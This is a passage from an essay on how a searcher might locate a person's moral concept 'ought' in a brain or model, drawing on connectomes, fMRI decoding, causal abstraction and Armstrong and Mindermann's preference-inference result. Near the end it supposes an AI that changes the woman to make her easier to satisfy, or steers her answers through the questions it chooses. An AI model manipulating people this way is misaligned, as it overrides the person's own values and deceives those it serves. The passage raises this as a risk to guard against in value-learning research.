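Most of the tests described so far require pausing a mind, changing one state and running the same Sunday again, which nobody can do with a person. Neuroscientists can model a fly's brain neuron by neuron, but a fly has no concept of "ought". They can also scan people making moral judgments, but a scanner blurs together the activity of huge numbers of neurons.

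### Wiring maps and emulations

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that connect them. The neuron counts below come from *Research Report* (2025), the web version of Zanichelli and colleagues' report on brain emulation.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | about 300 | Complete |
| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | In preparation |
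| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | Complete for a female brain (2024) and a male central nervous system (2026) |
| Mouse | about 70 million | Parts of the brain |
| Human | about 86 billion | Small fragments |

A wiring map does not show how the neurons behave, so modellers have to add that behaviour themselves. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems demonstrated a simulation of 139,255 fly neurons that makes a virtual body walk and groom itself. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) points out that the simulation's connections never change, so it cannot form memories. A comparable model of the woman could not learn of a new promise on Monday and remember it the following Sunday.

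许 (2026), in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, describes a more informative model that researchers presented at the Society for Neuroscience's 2026 meeting. They linked each of a fly's 96 leg muscles to the neurons that contract it, and thousands of bristles and other receptors to sensory neurons. When they prompted the virtual fly to turn, a group of neurons running down from the brain showed activity similar to that seen in live flies making the same movement. Activating those neurons also made the virtual fly turn. The researchers could therefore both read and change the relevant state, as a search for "ought" requires, but this state only controls steering.

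Realistic behaviour alone would have been much weaker evidence. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected a worm's connectome to a virtual fly's body and trained an artificial network to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The virtual fly walked much like a real one, even though worms have no legs. A simulation of the woman could similarly visit her father on the right Sundays because of components its builders had trained to fill gaps in the data. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) found that, among the popular demonstrations that followed the release of the male fly's map, most of those with available source code did not show a full loop from sensation to movement.

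Researchers lack nearly all the data needed to emulate a human brain. They have run simulations approaching the human brain in size, but these use simplified neurons, and size does not make a simulation resemble anyone in particular. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has recorded the activity of any animal's full brain at single-neuron resolution. Without such recordings, modellers cannot check whether an emulation's internal activity matches the original's.

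Mapping the wiring alone would be very expensive. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) shows mapping costs falling towards about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would put a human brain at roughly $86 billion. But Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate that mapping a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for people to correct the traced neurons. That comes to between $100 and $300 per neuron, so getting down to $1 depends on automating the corrections. Current methods also require preserved tissue, so nobody could map the woman's whole brain at this resolution while she was alive. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* describes modelling a human brain as still out of reach.

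### Scans of people judging right and wrong

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures the changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity in living people. It records them in small blocks called voxels. *Decoding moral judgments from neural representations of intentions* (Koster-Hale, Saxe and colleagues, 2013) used voxels of 3 by 3 by 4 millimetres and took a reading every two seconds. A voxel that size can contain hundreds of thousands of neurons.

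Researchers looked for a difference in brain activity between intentional and accidental harm. In their first experiment, 23 adults read stories in which they harmed someone, such as a cousin with a peanut allergy, and learned only at the end whether they had known about the danger. They then rated how much blame they deserved. The researchers examined four brain regions that people use to think about other people's thoughts. In each region, they tested whether the activity pattern for one set of intentional harms resembled the pattern for other intentional harms more than the pattern for accidental ones.

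Only the right temporo-parietal junction, a region above and behind the right ear, showed this difference. Two more experiments, with 16 and 14 adults, gave the same result. In the pooled data from all three, patterns of the same kind correlated at about 0.74 and patterns of different kinds at about 0.67. The difference is small but fairly convincing, partly because the wording of the stories varied. Some stated whether a person knew of a danger, while others used identical grammar and changed only what the person believed, such as whether some beef was safe or rotten.

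Participants with more distinct patterns for intentional and accidental harms also distinguished more sharply between them when assigning blame (r = 0.6 in 29 people). Other results from the study count against taking this correlation as evidence that the region contains the moral judgment. The patterns also differed in the third experiment, where participants answered factual questions and made no moral judgments. In a fourth, the researchers found no such difference in 16 autistic adults, who nevertheless judged intentional harms much more blameworthy than accidental ones. Koster-Hale and colleagues describe the activity as representing one input to moral judgment, in this case the intention behind a harmful act.

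Hopp, Amir and colleagues (2023), in *Moral foundations elicit shared and dissociable cortical activation modulated by political ideology*, scanned 64 people as they judged short descriptions of moral violations and of breaches of social convention. Moral violations produced more activity than conventional ones in areas people use to think about other minds. A classifier could also use patterns of activity across the cortex to tell apart the kinds of moral concern that Moral Foundations Theory distinguishes. Tasoff (2023), in *Moral reasoning found to display characteristic patterns in the brain*, explains that the researchers tested the classifier on people whose scans it had not trained on, so the patterns are partly shared between people.

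This result locates moral content, meaning the kind of violation someone is reading about. Stories about cruelty differ from stories about disloyalty in their characters and events as well as in the moral concern they raise, and a classifier can use any of these differences. *MoralNet* (2025) showed 30 people 120 pictures and could distinguish every pair of ten moral categories using only activity in the occipital lobe, which mainly processes vision. The woman's visual areas would presumably also respond differently to a picture of her father alone and one of him with friends, whatever she thought she ought to do.

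When people make moral and non-moral decisions about the same stimuli, differences in content can't explain differences in brain activity. *Moral and perceptual conflict processing are implemented by distinct brain activation* reports an experiment in which people alternated between moral and perceptual choices about identical stimuli. One mathematical model of decision-making fitted both kinds of choice, but conflict between the options produced different brain patterns. In some areas, including the temporo-parietal junction, stronger conflict had opposite effects on the signal for the two kinds of choice. However, the researchers measured how strongly the options conflicted, not what the person concluded.

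### A decoder for wrongness

*A sensitive and specific neural signature robustly predicts graded computations*, a preprint by Hopp, Youk and colleagues, comes closest to locating a judgment. They trained a linear model on brain scans of 64 people in Santa Barbara to predict how wrong people rated an act, from 1 to 4. They then tested it on three other samples and compared it with an existing model that predicts negative emotion in response to pictures. The numbers are correlations between the predictions and people's own ratings.

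| Sample | People | Wrongness model | Negative-emotion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santa Barbara, original | 64 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Santa Barbara, new | 30 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| Duke | 27 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Amsterdam | 30 | 0.42 | 0.22 |

The wrongness model predicted ratings in all three new samples, although a correlation of 0.42 accounts for only about 18% of the variation. It hardly predicted how negative people felt about unpleasant pictures (0.04) or how disgusted they were by disgusting ones (0.03). This is some evidence that it detects more than unpleasantness, but it was trained on text, so the switch to pictures may also have weakened its predictions.

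The model may still rely partly on the topic of a story, since some kinds of violation are worse on average than others. Comparing stories within a single kind of violation can test this. In the original sample, the responses of one version of the model correlated with individuals' ratings within each of seven moral categories, with averages from 0.77 to 0.90, but the correlation was only 0.20 for breaches of convention. However, Hopp, Youk and colleagues also compared the model's average response to each story with the story's average rating in new samples from Santa Barbara and Amsterdam, and found a significant relationship in only one category, sanctity. Each category contained few stories, so these tests could easily have missed a real effect.

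If the result for conventions holds up, people may differ from the language models that Liga and colleagues tested, whose most important attention heads served every standard. But the brain model does not identify a single state that a searcher could copy or remove. It draws on many areas, and leaving out the occipital lobe lowered its correlation in the original sample only from 0.78 to 0.71. The participants were also rating other people's acts, so these scans do not show whether the same activity would guide the woman's own choices, as her "ought" must.

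### From an active region to a thought

Researchers often infer from activity in a brain region that a person is engaged in a certain mental process, because earlier studies found the same region active during that process. Russell Poldrack called this reverse inference in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), and showed that the inference is weaker the more often other processes also activate the region.

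Suppose the woman spends 20 of 100 moments in a scanner making moral judgments, and that a region is active in 80% of those moments. It is also active in 30% of the other 80, for example when she wonders whether her sister knows the train times. The region is then active 16 times during moral judgments and 24 times otherwise, so the probability that she is making a moral judgment when it is active is

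16 / (16 + 24) = 40%.

If other thoughts activated the region only 5% of the time, the probability would be 16 / (16 + 4) = 80%. The region would respond to moral judgment just as often, but its activity would be much better evidence that the person was making a moral judgment.

Poldrack used a database of published studies to calculate how well activity in Broca's area, which textbooks associate with language, indicates that a task involves language. Starting from even odds, activity there raised the probability only to 69%. The same problem arises in inferring moral judgment from activity in the temporo-parietal junction, since people use that region to think about beliefs and intentions in general.

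Decoding whole patterns helps if researchers train or test the decoder on many other mental processes, as Hopp, Youk and colleagues began to do with disgust. A decoder that must choose among moral categories will output one even if the woman is thinking about lunch. Before using it to find her moral judgments, a searcher would need to know how often it gives false alarms during ordinary thoughts.

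### A processor whose workings are known

Neuroscientists usually cannot check their conclusions against a known answer. To avoid this problem, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied their field's methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and games consoles, in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

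Jonas and Kording disabled each of the chip's 3,510 transistors in turn. This had no effect for 1,565 of them, stopped all three games for 1,560, and stopped some games but not others for the remaining 385. Those 385 carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that one game happens to need in a way the others do not. Someone who did not know how the chip worked might conclude that it contained "Donkey Kong transistors". They also found transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the pixel on the screen, although the function of these transistors was not to represent brightness.

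Researchers could make a similar mistake with the patients whose ventromedial damage changes their moral conduct, since the damaged tissue may do something more general that moral conduct requires. These methods might work better on brains than on this chip, because the chip loads each game from memory and runs it on the same hardware, while a person's long-term knowledge depends on changes in the brain's own connections. Jonas and Kording's result therefore does not show that the methods fail on brains, but it does give researchers a reason to try them first on systems with known answers. Someone searching for a moral concept could build a small artificial agent with a known "ought" and check whether the search finds it.

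### A learned signal for "good"

Scans and wiring maps start from the adult brain. Another approach is to look for the mechanism by which a brain comes to value anything. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on theories of the brain, does this in *Valence & Normativity* (2023), part of a series of posts. He describes valence as a brain signal, distinct from pleasure, that evaluates whatever the person is currently thinking. A thought with positive valence tends to stay and lead to action, while the brain tends to drop a thought with negative valence and try another.

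Innate circuits, mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, react to events such as pain, food or company. Other parts of the brain learn to predict those reactions, so a thought acquires valence before anything happens. If the woman once enjoyed her father's company, for example, the idea of a visit might now have positive valence. Byrnes proposes that judgments of "good" and "bad" are built from valence, so that when she calls the visit good, she is roughly expressing the positive valence the idea has for her.

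This would let a searcher start with a few old circuits that lie in much the same place in everyone and work outwards to the thoughts that drive them, instead of looking through the whole cortex for a representation of "good".

However, valence also explains wanting. On a Sunday when the woman stays in bed while judging that she ought to visit her father, the thought of staying has won, so the valence signal appears to favour staying. Byrnes can reply that thoughts about oneself have valence too, so she may find the idea of getting up unpleasant but the idea of being a daughter who visits her father attractive. This plausibly explains a higher-order preference, but the searcher would then have to find the woman's thought about herself, which means returning to the cortex. That thought could also be attractive only because she imagines her sister's admiration. Valence is therefore a reasonable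 candidate for an ingredient of "good", but a much less convincing one for "ought".

### Why the genome supplies no address

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that genes cannot point directly at learned concepts. A child's concept of death, for example, forms through experience, in some pattern of connections that did not exist when the genome was fixed. To attach fear directly to that concept, the genome would have to specify in advance how to find it. Turner compares this to finding the concept of a tree inside a trained artificial network, which is hard even for researchers who can inspect the finished network.

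Turner concludes that the genome probably specifies simpler things, such as learning rules and reactions to sensations, and that values develop from these as a person learns. If so, a searcher should not expect "ought" to be at a genetically fixed spot, or to have the same detailed representation in the woman and her sister. But the searcher has an advantage over the genome, because the concept already exists when the search begins.

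Geoffrey Miller objected later in 2022 that twin and family studies find many values to be substantially heritable. This shows that genes influence values, but genes could do so by making someone more anxious or sociable, which would change what they learn. A more direct objection is that genes might influence a concept without specifying its exact location. Koster-Hale and colleagues found the regions for thinking about other minds in most of their participants, and the wrongness model from Santa Barbara worked to some extent in Amsterdam. If learning tends to put similar concepts in similar places, genes could influence a broad class of concepts by wiring up the area where they usually form. Turner's argument is therefore stronger for a specific concept, such as the woman's idea of what she owes her father, than for a broad one, such as harm to another person.

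### Models trained on human choices

Since nobody can emulate a person, someone looking for moral concepts might instead examine a model that predicts people's behaviour. The best-known example is Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues presented in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They further trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 on written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, which contained more than 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people.

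Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than the original Llama and, in nearly every experiment, better than the models psychologists had designed for that task. It could still predict choices when Binz and colleagues changed the story around a task, and it could do so in moral dilemmas, which its training had not included. The extra training also made its internal activity a better predictor of people's brain scans.

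None of this shows that Centaur contains the concepts people use. Suppose the woman has visited her father every second Sunday for a year because that is her turn. One model predicts her visits by representing whose turn it is, and another by counting the days since her last visit. The two models make the same predictions for every Sunday on record, but if her brother cancels, only the first will predict the extra visit. Even a model that predicts the extra visit might, like the diary model, contain only a forecast of what she will do. The match with brain scans is additional evidence, but a network's activity can predict a scan simply because both reflect the same text or the same stage of a task.

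Critics have found cases where Centaur behaves unlike a person. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, found that it could recall as many as 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, while people typically recall about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the task instructions with an order to choose a particular answer. A person would have followed the new order, but Centaur often kept predicting the choices people had made under the original instructions. It had apparently learned statistical patterns in the transcripts that let it do well without understanding the task.

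Centaur can still help predict what people will choose, which was much of its purpose. But like a general-purpose language model, it learned from many people at once. Even if one of its internal states passed every test for "ought", that state would not be the woman's own concept of "ought".

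## Choosing between candidates when several fit or none does

After all the tests, a searcher may still have several candidates for the woman's "ought", or several decision algorithms that each match her brain but put "ought" in different places. Her brain has so many states that a searcher who can group them freely can make them match almost any algorithm. Philosophers noticed this problem long before anyone could examine a large neural network.

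### A rock that changes its mind

In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton, a machine defined by a list of states and rules for moving between them. Chalmers (1996) sets out the argument and replies to it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*

A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because radiation from its surroundings keeps altering it. Between 12:00 and 12:07, we can call the states it passes through in the first minute s1, those in the second minute s2, and so on up to s7. We can then map an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, onto the rock by defining A as "s1, s3, s5 or s7" and B as "s2, s4 or s6". The rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, as the automaton requires. If A stands for "I ought to visit my father" and B for "I may stay at home", this mapping implies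 that the rock changes its moral judgment every minute.

Chalmers answers that a match on one occasion is not enough. To implement the automaton, the rock would have to move to state B whenever it was in state A, however it got there. But a gust of wind at 12:03 could have put it in some other state. An automaton may also have states that never came up in those seven minutes, and Putnam's definitions don't specify what the rock would do in them.

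Chalmers goes on to show that this reply excludes less than it seems to. A system implements every automaton that takes no input if it contains a clock, which reliably runs through a fixed sequence, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. The clock makes the transitions reliable, and the dial settings provide spare states to represent the automaton states that the actual run never reaches. For automata with inputs and outputs, a system with the right outward behaviour needs only a dial and a record of all its past inputs. With these additions, a machine that answers zero to everything would also implement a program that tests whether each number is prime before answering zero.

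Chalmers therefore describes minds with automata whose states have several parts. Each part corresponds to a separate region of the physical system, and its next value can depend on all the other parts. In the woman's case, one part might hold "my father is alone", another "it is my turn", and a third her verdict. Changing the first while holding the second fixed must then change the third in the way the automaton specifies. A rock has no parts related in this way. False matches remain possible in principle, but they would require every part to store the previous values of all the others. A system with three parts would triple in size at each step, reaching about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size after 100 steps.

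Bishop, in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, disputes using what a system would have done to decide whether it has a mind. Whoever is right, the searcher needs facts about what the system would do, because the AI has to know what the woman would judge on future Sundays.

Chalmers's argument excludes the rock, but he expects a brain to implement many automata, at different levels of detail, and says that the choice between them may depend on our purposes. A searcher could therefore find two descriptions of the woman that both satisfy Chalmers's conditions but give conflicting accounts of her "ought".

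### Many explanations of one small network

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) connects Putnam's problem to current research on neural networks. Causal abstraction makes Chalmers's demand precise. It resembles Ku's condition for matching a brain to an algorithm, but it applies to interventions, so the network and the algorithm must still match after someone changes a state in one and the corresponding state in the other. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that looser limits on the translation may allow too many claims about what a system represents.

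Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured how many explanations pass such tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One can calculate this as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Both methods give the same answers through different steps.

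They found 85 circuits, or parts of the network, that compute the function perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations as a series of logical steps. They also started from two algorithms and searched for places in the network that respond to interventions as each algorithm predicts. After discarding narrower versions of the same match, they still had 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

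As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations to choose between rose from 38 to 910,000, and none of the networks had exactly one.

These were toy networks that had learned one simple function, so the numbers don't carry over to a brain. Networks that learned several functions at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four functions, and a brain does far more than four things, so it might have fewer still. But "exclusive or" has only four cases, so explanations that match on all four match on every possible input. Two explanations of the woman could make the same predictions for every Sunday the searcher has tested and different predictions for the next one.

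Méloux and colleagues mention the pragmatic option of accepting any explanation that predicts and controls the system well enough. This suits an engineer who wants to fix a fault, but it suits a value specification less well, because someone would first have to decide which results are good enough for the woman, and that decision depends on the values the AI is trying to find.

### When the translation does the work

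Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that causal abstraction becomes trivial if nothing limits the translation. Any algorithm for a task then matches any network that performs it, given four other assumptions: the possible inputs can be listed, every layer preserves all the information about the input, for each output every layer has some pattern of activity that would produce it, and the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. The theorem covers interventions that use values real inputs can produce.

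Roughly, an unrestricted translation can recover the whole input from the brain's activity, work out what the algorithm would do, and choose activity that produces that answer. Suppose the woman visits her father exactly when he is alone, and her sister approves of exactly those visits. Such a translation could match her brain perfectly both to an algorithm that responds to his loneliness and to one that responds to her sister's approval.

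Sutter and colleagues also trained such translations to match language models with random settings, which had learned nothing, to an algorithm for working out who receives a gift in a sentence about two people. The translations were 100% accurate.

The theorem shows that a perfect translation exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new cases. Accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. The problem also doesn't arise in this general form for linear translations, which can only rotate or stretch the space of activity. But some concepts appear to have non-linear representations, and Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how complex a translation to allow.

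Linear translations can also be misleading. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) proved that a linear translation can join a direction that detects something about the input to an unrelated direction that changes the output, provided the two directions are distinct enough. They call the result a parasite feature. In one experiment, they made a model appear to choose between "is" and "are" according to whether the subject was a man or a woman, although a competent model of English has no such rule.

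A second experiment tested a more believable feature. Llama 3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, and a plausible algorithm for this includes carrying the one. The researchers found a feature that seemed to represent this step, since changing it usually changed the tens digit as expected. But when they deleted the two dimensions their translation had used, the model still got 98.8% right. This is strong evidence against the feature but not proof, because other components may have compensated.

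A parasite feature for "ought" might combine a state that detects whether the woman's father is alone with an unrelated state that makes her put on her coat. Patching it would make her go to the station, and the searcher would wrongly conclude that her sense of duty responds to whether he is alone.

### One set of actions, opposite preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied an AI that observes only behaviour. They assume it is given a person's full policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation. The AI has to split this policy into a reward function, which scores actions, and a planner, which turns the reward function into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes.

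They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same policy. The table applies their main examples to the woman's visits.

| What she values | How she chooses | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Her father's company, among other things | Sensibly, with some ordinary mistakes | Visits every second Sunday |
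| The exact opposite of all that | As badly as possible by her own standards, apart from the same mistakes | Visits every second Sunday |
| Nothing | The same way whatever she values | Visits every second Sunday |
| Whatever she happens to do | By taking the action with the highest immediate score | Visits every second Sunday |

More observation cannot help, because the AI already knows everything she would do. Preferring the simplest explanation does not settle the choice either. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward function. In any reasonable programming language, the last two rows are about as simple as any explanation can be, and the second row is about as simple as the first. They also argue for the conjecture that the explanation people would find sensible is more complex than the last two.

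The result is compatible with people learning what others want. People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about what counts as reasonable. An AI would need some of these assumptions too, and it cannot get them from behaviour alone.

The result also doesn't apply directly to a search inside a mind. In the paper's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have guessed from his confident manner that he has the better hand. She calls either way, but her algorithm uses the cards in the first case and his manner in the second. Looking inside her mind therefore helps to tell the two cases apart, as long as the searcher can tell which internal state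 represents the cards.

### What each remedy excludes

Preferring simpler translations rules out those that are little more than long lists of exceptions, but it often leaves several explanations. Méloux and colleagues found that more than one explanation remained even when they preferred the sparsest circuit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a model with two equally minimal explanations that a symmetry of the model turns into each other, so any preference that respects the symmetry must rank them equally. The same is true of the two groupings of the four-state brain, because exchanging b2 and b4 turns one grouping into the other without changing the brain's behaviour.

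Another remedy is to accept only natural categories. "s1, s3, s5 or s7" looks like an arbitrary collection, while "believes that her father is alone" looks like a real kind of state. Chalmers doubts that there is an objective distinction between natural and unnatural physical states that could support this remedy. A more modest standard is to prefer states that the woman's mind uses for many purposes. If the same state affects her plans, her advice to her brother and her guilt, a translation has to get all of these right. This standard excludes the rock, but it may not exclude her prediction of her sister's approval, which may also have many uses.

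Charity, the part of Ku's criteria that favours reading people as reasonable, excludes the second row of the table, in which the woman always chooses badly by her own standards. But the searcher has to decide what to be charitable about. On a Sunday when the woman stays in bed, being charitable about her choice suggests she values rest more than the visit, while being charitable about her judgment suggests she values the visit and is being weak. Ideas of what is sensible also vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. A searcher who thinks children must look after their parents might conclude that a woman accepts this duty when she doesn't.

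The most direct response to the theorem about unrestricted translations is to limit which translations are allowed. The searcher can require translations to be linear, or to work on people and places that weren't used to fit them. The second requirement is easier to defend because it doesn't assume anything about how brains store information. But strict limits can exclude the right answer. Chalmers admits that requiring each part of an automaton to have its own physical region may be too strict, since a computer can move the same variable around its memory.

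The searcher could also ask the woman. She can't tell by introspection which neurons matter, but the searcher can describe what each candidate implies: "According to this one, you needn't go if your sister tells you not to bother. Is that right?" Her answer is evidence the other remedies don't provide. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's judgments of their own values change with things as trivial as the order of the questions. The searcher should therefore ask about many cases, in different orders, and give more weight to answers that stay the same.

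### A scored comparison

Suppose these remedies leave four candidates, and the searcher scores each from 0 to 1 on four tests. The first measures whether the candidate responds when there are no moral words. The next two measure whether it is independent of the woman's audience and of her desires. The last measures how much her judgments and actions change when the searcher removes it. The scores are invented.

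| Candidate | No moral words | Audience | Desire | Removal | Equal weights | Removal counts for 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word detector | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.19 |
| Approval predictor | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Desire | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Judgment | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.725 | 0.59 |

With equal weights of 0.25, judgment scores highest. If removal has a weight of 0.7 and the other three tests 0.1 each, desire scores highest, with a total of 0.09 + 0.08 + 0 + 0.63 = 0.80. When the other three tests share the remaining weight equally, desire overtakes judgment once removal's weight exceeds about 0.37.

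The data are the same in both columns, so choosing the weights means taking a view about what "ought" is. Someone who gives removal most of the weight treats "ought" mainly as whatever drives the woman's behaviour. Someone who thinks moral judgments are a kind of desire would also object to the third test, because it penalises a candidate for being a desire.

Equal weights are not neutral either, because the result depends on how the searcher divides up the tests. If the searcher removed each candidate in two different ways, got the same scores both times and counted the two removals as separate tests, desire would win 0.70 to 0.68.

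Removal can also mislead in practice. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, set 12 neurons to zero in a small language model that was answering questions about capital cities. This reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, but replacing the neurons' activity with their activity from other questions made almost no difference. The neurons seemed to supply a nearly constant signal that the model needed for every question, rather than information about a particular city. Similarly, the woman's "desire" state might score 0.9 because silencing it leaves her too listless to do anything.

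Ignoring the removal test would also be a mistake, because that test exposed the false "carry the one" feature. The searcher could instead set a minimum score for every test. If each candidate must score at least 0.3 on all four, only judgment passes, whatever the weights. This rule still assumes that "ought" must be partly independent of desire, but it makes that assumption explicit, so others can dispute it. A searcher who prefers weights should report the range of weights over which the same candidate wins.

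### Acting without a clear winner

When no candidate clearly wins, the AI can abstain from acting on the woman's "ought" until it knows more. It can also keep several candidates and give each a weight, or it can ask her.

Abstaining is safest when waiting does little harm, but her father is alone while the AI waits. Weighting the candidates lets the AI act on what they agree about, which may be most of what matters, but an unlikely candidate can dominate the result. Suppose judgment has a weight of 0.95 and predicted approval has a weight of 0.05. An ordinary visit scores 10 on both, for a total of 10. Paying her sister to praise her all day scores −10 on judgment but 1,000 on approval, for a total of −9.5 + 50 = 40.5, so the AI would pay the sister. If every score has to lie between −10 and 10, the payment's approval score drops to 10 and its total to −9, so the AI would choose the visit.

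Such limits reduce the problem but do not remove it. Armstrong and Mindermann bound their rewards and show that an AI may still gain by changing a person to suit an unlikely reward function, if that function is easy to satisfy and the change loses little reward under the likely one. So the searcher should also forbid the AI from changing the woman to make her easier to satisfy. Asking her has a similar risk, because an AI that chooses the questions can influence her answers.

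The best option depends on why no candidate wins. One possibility is that the role of "ought" is spread over many parts of her brain. Yavuz found something similar in three language models. The models answered questions that require an intermediate step, such as going from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to the answer, Scar. Copying the activity of 12 neurons from a question about the hero usually changed the model's preferred answer to "Simba". Among the questions where this worked, two separate groups of neurons within the 12 could each change the preference alone in 3 of 10 in one model, 7 of 10 in another and 7 of 8 in the third.

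Finding several candidate locations for a concept may not be a problem if they all do the same job. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports differently structured circuits that implement identical functions, in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. But in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), the rival circuits were not interchangeable, so the searcher has to check whether the candidates produce the same verdicts in new cases.

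If several candidates each hold part of the woman's concept, abstaining would mean rejecting the concept only because it is spread out. Giving the parts separate weights would count one concept several times, and it could outweigh a rival just by having more parts. The searcher should combine the parts and test the whole. If they disagree about a case, the woman can say which verdict is right, even though she can't say which neurons are. A partial match also needs a partial score. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that causal abstraction treats a match as all or nothing, which makes incomplete explanations hard to compare.

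The woman may also have several "oughts". Suppose she is a nurse, and one state guides what she thinks she owes her family while another guides what she thinks she owes her patients. Both persist against her wishes, and both lead to guilt. They usually agree, but one Sunday the ward is short of staff and her father is alone. The AI should abstain only where the two states conflict, because abstaining altogether would discard everything they agree on. Weighting them could impose a trade-off she has never made, or produce a compromise, such as half a shift and a ten-minute visit, that she might think fails everyone. Asking her is the best option here, because she would have to settle the conflict anyway. But she may answer differently at the hospital than in her father's kitchen, and her answer may be a new decision rather than a report of a priority she already had.

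A person's moral concept may also change over time. At twenty, the woman may have thought she ought to do whatever her father said, and at fifty that she ought to do what he needs. The searcher should first check whether the concept itself has changed. If she has only learned that he is lonelier than she had thought, she is reaching a new verdict by applying the same concept to new facts. The searcher could test this by giving identical facts to an emulation of her from each age.

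If the person's concept has changed, abstaining until it settles could mean waiting for the rest of her life. Keeping both versions with weights would give influence to a view she has outgrown. Using only the latest version is also risky, because illness or years of pressure may have caused the change. Asking her now favours her present view, because she will judge the old one by her current standards. The searcher could describe how the change happened and ask whether she approves of that process. The AI should also repeat the search from time to time, and must not count a change it caused as evidence that its earlier actions were right.

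In some people, the search may find nothing that fits well. Suppose a man never feels guilt, and his best candidate for a moral concept scores 0.4. Without a minimum score, the AI would adopt this candidate simply because it scored highest. Before concluding that the man lacks the concept, the searcher should run the same search for one he plainly has, such as "promise" or "brother". If that fails too, the method is probably at fault.

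If it succeeds, his "ought" may play a different role. Perhaps he blames himself through shame at losing face, and the description covered only guilt. If the AI abstained, it would leave him out, and an AI serving many people would ignore exactly those who differ most from the people its designers had in mind. If it gave weight to poor candidates, it might treat his fear of punishment as his morality. If it asked him, he might fluently repeat what others call obligatory, as some philosophers suspect EVR of doing.

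The searcher could rewrite the description to fit the person, using the inferences he draws and the reasons he accepts, but should set aside half of his cases to test it. If the new description fails on those cases, the AI has no basis for attributing an "ought" to him. The AI could still respect his preferences and objections, as long as it doesn't present them as his moral judgments.
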